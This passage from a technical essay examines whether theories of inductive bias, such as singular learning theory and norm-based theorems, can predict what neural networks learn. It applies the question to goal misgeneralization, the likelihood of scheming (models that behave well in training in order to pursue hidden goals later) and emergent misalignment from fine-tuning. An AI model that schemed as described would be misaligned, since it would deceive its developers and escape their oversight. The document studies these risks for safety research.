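### The Bayesian account

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from probability instead of from an optimiser. It assigns every weight vector a prior probability φ(w) before seeing data. After n examples, the probability of w is proportional to

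φ(w) e^(−nL(w)),

where L is the average negative log-likelihood, such as the cross-entropy loss. This is the Bayesian posterior. The probability of a region of weights depends both on how low the loss is there and on how much of the region has a low loss.

The local learning coefficient, written λ in this literature but Λ here to distinguish it from weight decay, measures the second of these. Around a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within a small δ of the lowest value shrinks roughly as δ^Λ. If the loss near the minimum is a sum of k squares, one for each of k weights, then Λ = k/2. With ten weights, Λ is therefore 5 at a minimum that constrains all of them and 4 at one that leaves two free. For a single weight w with loss w⁴, which is flatter near zero than w², Λ is ¼ instead of ½. A lower coefficient means that more nearby weights do almost equally well, which the theory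 treats as a simpler solution. The word "singular" refers to models, such as neural networks, that violate the assumption in classical statistics that every change of the weights changes the model.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the theory's main formula to compare solutions. For large n, the negative logarithm of a region's unnormalised posterior probability is approximately

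nL(u) + Λ(u) log n,

where u is the best solution in the region. The posterior prefers the region with the lower total. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a coefficient 10 lower. The simpler solution then wins as long as n/log n is below 10/0.01 = 1,000, which means up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, the more accurate solution wins. The theory thus predicts sudden switches between kinds of solution as data accumulate.

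It also predicts that the expected loss on new data exceeds its lowest possible value by about Λ/n. With Λ = 50 and n = 10,000 examples, the excess is 0.005. The prediction applies to the average of all models weighted by the posterior, whereas training produces a single network.

Λ can be calculated exactly for only a few kinds of model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) estimate it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* by sampling weights near the trained ones with noisy gradient steps. They applied the method to image and language models, and to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Linear networks are a useful test because their true coefficients are known.

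### From the posterior to gradient training

The formula doesn't refer to an optimiser, so applying it to a trained network requires an argument that training behaves like posterior sampling. In principle, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does. It adds random noise to each gradient step, and after enough time it visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) extends the comparison to ordinary mini-batch training. If the steps and batches are small and the gradient noise varies slowly with the weights, training approximately samples from a posterior whose temperature is proportional to η/(nB), where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The learning rate would therefore enter the formula through the temperature, and a higher temperature gives the loss less influence.

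*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that training is unlikely to sample from the posterior in real networks, because even Langevin dynamics would need unrealistically long runs. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent also gets the probabilities wrong on small scales. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order of limits also matters. Taking the noise to zero first gives gradient flow, whose endpoint can depend on the starting point, while taking time to infinity first gives the posterior, which does not depend on it.

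Some recent results narrow the gap. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) argues that late in training, stochastic gradient descent settles locally into a version of the posterior that accounts for which weights it can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes how noise moves the weights among exact fits. For example, the loss x₁⁴x₂² is zero whenever either weight is zero. The coefficient is ½ on the line x₂ = 0 and ¼ on the line x₁ = 0. If the weights start on the first line, noise keeps pushing x₂ slightly away from zero. The valley around this line widens as x₁ approaches zero, and on average the noise produces a drift of −2/x₁ towards the wider part. This drift grows without limit near the point where the lines cross, so the weights reach that point and then stay on the line x₁ = 0, which has the lower coefficient.

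Larsson's analysis requires noise of equal strength in every direction and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. It identifies a candidate for the limiting motion but doesn't prove that training converges to it. Weight decay is easy to include as an extra pull towards zero along the set of exact fits.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, concedes in an interview with Filan (*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*) that the step from the posterior to gradient training has no rigorous justification. He says researchers can still test the predictions. If they know two solutions to a problem and can estimate the coefficient of each, they can predict which has the higher posterior probability and check whether training leads to the same one. The coefficient also has a meaning independent of the posterior, because it describes how the loss responds to changes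 in the weights. If it keeps tracking the structures that form inside networks, Murfet expects the missing proof to seem unimportant in practice.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one such test, in which transformers learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher coefficient. The posterior would switch between solutions in the same order as n grows. But the comparison replaces the number of examples with the number of training steps, and no theorem gives a conversion between the two.

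The reply is reasonable when the coefficient is used for measurement, but less so when the theory is used for prediction. Murfet trusts changes in the estimates for language models more than their absolute values, but predicting which solution will be favoured requires the difference between two coefficients. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also had to tune the sampler to keep its estimates numerically stable. Initialisation is also a difficulty. It can enter the formula through the prior, whose contribution stays constant as n grows, yet in diagonal networks the initial scale can determine which solution a finite run reaches. Murfet suggests, without having worked it out, that the constant term may matter at the sample sizes of real experiments.

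### How the candidates compare

The table compares this account with four kinds of formula from earlier sections. The third row covers Q_μ for diagonal networks and the quadratic penalty for early-stopped least squares.

| Candidate | Inputs | Holds approximately? | From weights to behaviour | Checked on new runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed norm | Data, sometimes starting weights | For a ReLU neuron, but not for matrix completion | Complete for linear models; reaches an algorithm for modular addition | Yes, with mixed results |
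| Modified loss | Data, starting weights, time, learning rate | Yes, while learning rate times curvature is well below 1 | None | Yes, with a small gain over gradient flow |
| Regulariser that changes with training time | Data, time or final loss; initialisation scale for Q_μ | For Q_μ, until the support vectors change | Complete, but only for linear models | Yes, in simulations |
| Trajectory-dependent norm | Data, degree of the network, the run itself | Proved only in the limit | None | Not as a forecast |
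| Singular learning theory | Data, number of examples, prior | For large n; the link to training is unproved | Ranks solutions that someone has already found | Yes, mostly in small models |

The candidate formulas that account for time and initialisation determine behaviour only in linear models. Singular learning theory can compare two algorithms in a non-linear network, but only after someone has found them. Its coefficient Λ is also a single number, so the leading terms of the formula are the same for any two solutions with equal loss and equal Λ, even if those solutions give different outputs on an unfamiliar input.

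### More theory or more measurement

Researchers have found mechanisms in simple models that later turned up in larger ones. In the diagonal network, they could calculate how initial scale and final loss trade off, and similar effects of scale appear in image classifiers. A partial formula can also rule out some outcomes, as the stability threshold rules out minima that are too sharp for the learning rate. Haim and colleagues used an incomplete theorem about KKT points to develop a method for recovering training images, which nobody would have found by measuring test accuracy.

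Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue from the history of steam engines. Engineers built the early ones by trial and error, but as pressures and temperatures rose, accidents made a theory of heat necessary for safety. They expect that AI systems operating far from their training conditions will likewise need a theory to be safe. They also present two opposing views, that experiment has been enough to advance machine learning so far, and that the link from data to structure to behaviour may be too complicated to understand. They concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

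For networks that already exist, measurement has worked better than theorems. Researchers can train a network a few more times from different starting weights to see how much initialisation matters, without a theorem that covers the architecture. They can also train small models across a range of settings and fit a rule to the results, as Das and colleagues did with their clocks. Such a rule can meet the first, second and fifth requirements without a proof.

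Measurement is less reliable for unfamiliar inputs, because a test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. A theory could help most with those inputs, but they are also where every candidate in the table is weakest once the network is non-linear. Until that changes, these formulas are useful for deciding what to measure and which settings to vary, but evidence about how a particular network behaves has to come from examining that network.

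## Predicting a large model's goals from inductive bias

Two goals can call for the same actions throughout training but different actions afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right".

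In another experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data gave it no reason to favour colour over shape, so the choice came from inductive bias.

The earlier diagonal network with the training input (1, 0.5) can serve as a small version of this problem. Suppose its two inputs measure how a right-hand option differs from a left-hand one in position and in coin size. In training, the right option has a small coin. On the new input (1, −2.5), the left option has a large one. Of the three runs that stopped at the same loss, the one with the largest initial weights picks the left option, which has the large coin, and the other two pick the right. The formula predicts this correctly, but only because we know which input represents the coin. Nobody has a comparable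 list of inputs for the goals of a large model.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. It proves in a lemma that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective outside those distributions. The lemma does not give a probability for this outcome, and calculating one would require knowing the inductive bias.

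### Scheming

A model is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) points out that a schemer and a model that sincerely wants what its developers want can look identical in training. When they do, which one training produces depends on inductive bias.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the arguments at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He compares schemers with three other kinds of model that could earn high reward: those that want what the developers reward, those that want something closely correlated with it, as in CoinRun, and those that want the reward itself.

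Carlsmith notes that an argument about which kind wins can use inductive bias in two ways. A property such as simplicity might help a model earn more reward, for example by freeing parameters for other work. Or training might favour simplicity as an "extra criterion", even between models with equal reward. The minimum-norm and max-margin theorems describe extra criteria, because they compare solutions that all fit the data. In a run that stops early or uses weight decay, training can end at a solution with slightly higher loss if the bias favours it enough.

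### Counting possible schemers

Carlsmith's counting argument is that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer because more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a sincere model has to want gold coins, but a schemer can want almost anything in the long run, since earning reward now may help it gain power later. Carlsmith thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting scheming depends on some version of this argument.

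The strict version requires training to pick roughly at random from all the models with high reward. No theorem about gradient descent shows that it does this, and the least-squares theorem shows the opposite, since training from zero always ends at the same exact fit. Singular learning theory weights solutions by volume, but nobody has computed the volumes of solutions with different goals.

Carlsmith also doubts the strict version. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, then a hundred extra steps would be enough to overcome the imbalance. A large run has far more steps than that. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version: many goals would lead to scheming, and we do not know which kind of model training favours, so scheming deserves substantial probability until someone gives a reason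 against it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected both versions in 2024 by showing that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. For example, a network can be trained to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999 using only 992 of the 100 million possible questions. There are 19,999 possible answers, so if training chose uniformly among all functions that fit the training set, the network would get about one new question in 20,000 right. Real networks trained on this task do generalise. Some weights fit the training data and fail on everything else, and they are often close to the weights that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training avoids them.

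Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Counting goals makes scheming look likely, while dividing them into "schemes" and "does not scheme" gives scheming a 50% probability. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The addition example is a good refutation of uniform counting over functions, but it can't justify a number that low. They would need evidence that inductive bias works against schemers, which they said existed but left mostly for later work.

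Carlsmith replied similarly that it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained large networks, and that learning it rarely happens does not tell us what else training favours. To use the rarity of overfitting as evidence against scheming, someone has to name a property that training favours and show that generalising networks and non-schemers have it while schemers lack it. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but some people think a bias towards simplicity makes schemers more likely.

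Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted algorithms, or settings of the weights, rather than functions, because a simple function can have an enormous number of implementations. For example, suppose every computer program has N bits and can ignore the ones it does not need. If the rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, then 2^(N−1,000) programs contain it. A table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits, so only about 2^(N−14,200) programs contain the table, whatever they do on other questions. Programs containing the rule outnumber those containing the table by a factor of about 2^13,200, so counting programs instead of functions predicts generalisation.

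This defends counting as a method but doesn't show whether a count would favor schemers. That depends on how much of the weight space leads to each kind of goal, and Hubinger concedes that nobody understands weight space well enough to say. Belrose answers that "more weight settings lead to scheming" is then an empirical claim that could easily be false, so the two sides disagree about the likely result of the count.

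Belrose suggested taking the count from kernel theory, which describes very wide networks. Hubinger agreed that this was the right kind of starting point but thought it hard to connect to deception. Pope had already encountered that difficulty in a review of research on inductive bias, *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup* (2022). Kernel theory can rank functions by how rapidly they oscillate, and so by how easily a network learns them, but no one knows how to write "deceptive" or "honest" as such a function.

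### Simpler goals

A second argument is based on how simple the goals are rather than how many there are. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training could produce one with a very simple goal, whereas a sincere model must have the goal the developers chose. The argument requires a bias toward simpler goals, under some definite measure of simplicity. Hubinger uses the length of the program one would write to reproduce the model's algorithm, while Carlsmith prefers the number of parameters the network itself uses.

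Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most about a million. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to understand its training, so a simpler goal could save parameters only in the step that turns a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, picking one out takes about 50 bits on average, or 50 parameters at one bit each. Carlsmith considers that negligible, and adds that a schemer may need extra parameters for its strategic reasoning.

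However, whether 50 bits is negligible depends on the kind of argument. Saving 50 parameters out of a trillion can hardly raise a model's reward. But if training also favored short algorithms apart from their reward, picking them with probability 2^(−length), a goal shorter by 50 bits would be about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The closest known theorem is the Levin bound. Under this bound, the probability that random weights implement a function is at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the length of the function's shortest program. This is only an upper limit, so a simple function may still be unlikely. The constant could also be far larger than 2⁵⁰, and the bound applies to random weights, not trained ones. Carlsmith suspects that the bound may be close to trivial.

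The theorems that do describe gradient descent use a different measure, the margin, and a bias towards large margins can favour a solution with many more parameters. In modular addition, for example, the maximum-margin network uses every frequency, although a much smaller network with a single frequency also solves the task.

A strong simplicity bias would also imply that training on gold coins should produce a model with the goal "maximise hydrogen" if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, partly because the path of training probably affects which goal the model learns.

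### Does the training path matter?

Counting and simplicity arguments compare finished models and ignore how training reached them. *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines training as path-dependent if small changes to the process can substantially change how the final model generalises. If path dependence is low, the inductive bias may have a closed form, and we could tell which of two algorithms training prefers by inspecting them. If it is high, we need a rule for what the network learns in the first tenth of training, another for what it learns next given the structures it has already formed, and so on.

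The evidence on path dependence in Hubinger's talk is mixed. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently. But networks that show delayed generalisation on arithmetic eventually reach the exact solution, whatever they did before. Other work found that gradient descent reaches a given solution with similar frequency to that with which random weights that fit the data implement it. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

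The theorems suggest that whether early training affects the limit depends on the setting. It does in least squares and under some Adam schedules, but not for gradient descent on a linear classifier with separable data. Delayed generalisation is weaker evidence for low path dependence than it looks, because a run that stops before switching to the generalising solution keeps the earlier one.

Some arguments for scheming depend on the path training takes. For example, a model might acquire an ambitious goal early on, as a by-product of learning something useful, and start to scheme once it understands that it is in training. To assess such an argument, we need to know in what order goals form and whether later training removes them. The theory of networks with very small initial weights predicts the order in which a network learns frequencies in modular addition, but no comparable theory exists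 for goals. Carlsmith notes that these arguments would matter less if training in effect compared the finished models directly.

Path dependence also affects how much developers can rely on a check made halfway through training. The results are more likely to hold at the end if path dependence is high, because if it is low, later training may replace the structures that developers examined.

### A measurement of narrow and general solutions

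The closest thing to a measurement comes from fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also became harmful on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

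A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit its training data by learning to give bad answers only about medicine, or by learning to give bad answers in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked why training finds the general solution. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict this result.

According to an earlier online account of the work, the team fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, changing only a small set of added parameters. They obtained the narrow solution by penalizing any change to the model's output probabilities outside medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. When a sixth of the data was bad advice, the model still became generally misaligned, and when the share was much smaller, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice at all.

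| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Lowest loss on the medical data after rescaling | Lower | Higher |
| Size of the added parameters at that loss | Usually smaller | Usually larger |
| Rise in loss when noise replaces part of the parameters | Slower | Faster |

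Training can therefore reach the narrow solution. But when the team removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back to the general solution, whether the added parameters formed a single vector or a low-rank update to a weight matrix.

### Is this a norm-based bias?

These results resemble the minimum-norm theorem, with the pretrained model as the starting point and the added parameters as the distance from it. But the theorem compares solutions with equal loss, whereas here the general solution also had the lower loss. Ordinary loss minimisation could therefore explain the drift without any implicit bias. In Carlsmith's terms, the general solution may earn more reward.

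Oddly, the general model does better on medical questions, even though it behaves worse everywhere. When discussing the results, one of the team suggested that this may be because the narrow model has to recognise medical questions before it gives bad advice, and cross-entropy penalises occasional failures heavily. If a narrow model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.01 in the rest, its average loss would be 0.33. A general model that always gave it 0.8 would have a loss of 0.22, although its average probability is lower. This hypothesis is not obviously right, since language models are normally very good at recognising medical questions.

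Even if training is biased towards small norms, the norm alone does not predict the outcome. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, one that responds to harmful answers of any kind and one that responds only to harmful medical answers. Its weights start at zero, and the target is 1. If the training input is (10, 1), the minimum-norm weights are about (0.099, 0.0099), and the output on a non-medical question, with input (10, 0), is 0.99. If the training input is instead (1, 10), the output on a non-medical question, with input (1, 0), is 0.01. The same theorem therefore predicts broad misalignment in the first case and almost none in the second.

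The concepts differ in how strongly the model already represents them, and that difference comes from pretraining. Soligo and colleagues likewise found that the general solution has more influence on the model's outputs over pretraining text. They show that a language model can represent general misalignment efficiently, but it is still unknown why pretraining produces such a representation. Models with equal pretraining loss can also have different features, so another base model might respond differently to the same medical data.

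### Rival explanations

Several papers from 2026 explain emergent misalignment in other ways. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predict it from the original model's internal activations. They measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They computed the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so distance predicts individual answers less well than the figure suggests.

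Li and colleagues also dispute the finding by Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on one general direction of misalignment. They found high similarity between models trained on medical and financial advice (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but none between models trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Rewriting the data from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. The direction may therefore be general only across prompts that look like requests for advice.

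The conclusion of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* is hard to reconcile with this. Four unrelated datasets share a small set of directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning and represent a kind of persona. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing them from the weight gradients left it at 26.6%. Li and colleagues deny that the effect is a switch of persona, because models told to act evil didn't show the same dependence on distance. But both papers, like Soligo and colleagues, trace the effect to representations that existed before fine-tuning.

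The role of training time is also in dispute. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, and stopping earlier often avoided it. If this is right, a prediction has to specify when training stops, as it does for the diagonal network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used learning-rate schedules that restart or cycle to look for a better-aligned solution with similar loss, and did not find a clear one. This is mild evidence against path dependence, though they concede that the schedules may not have led to different minima.

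As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested. This is partly because researchers use different models, datasets and training set-ups, which makes it hard to test one explanation against another.

### Predictions about goals that are now defensible

The best-supported predictions are about a particular base model and particular fine-tuning data. If two candidate behaviours both fit the data, researchers can train a version of the model with each behaviour, compare the versions' losses, norms and robustness to noise, and predict which behaviour ordinary fine-tuning will produce. They can then remove any constraint used in training and check the prediction. Researchers can also use the base model's activations to partly predict where the behaviour will spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used them to predict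 between 22% and 52% of the variance in alignment scores after fine-tuning.

The same grounds don't justify a probability that a large model will scheme. No theorem derives a preference over goals from a preference over weights, and the arguments of Carlsmith, Hubinger, Belrose and Pope each depend on a property of the bias that no one has measured. Emergent misalignment is little help, because the models that show it give harmful answers openly, while scheming is by definition hidden during training. I would still take the hazy argument as a reason to look for schemers, but not as an estimate of how many there are.

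Researchers could apply the method of Soligo and colleagues to scheming. They would build a schemer and a sincere model that behave the same way in training, then test whether further training turns one into the other. They would need a way to tell these two models apart by their internals, and a schemer built on purpose might differ from one that arose by accident.

For simpler goals, changing the data is often easier than predicting the bias. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. This may not work on a schemer, which would also go for the coin in those levels if it recognised them as part of its training.
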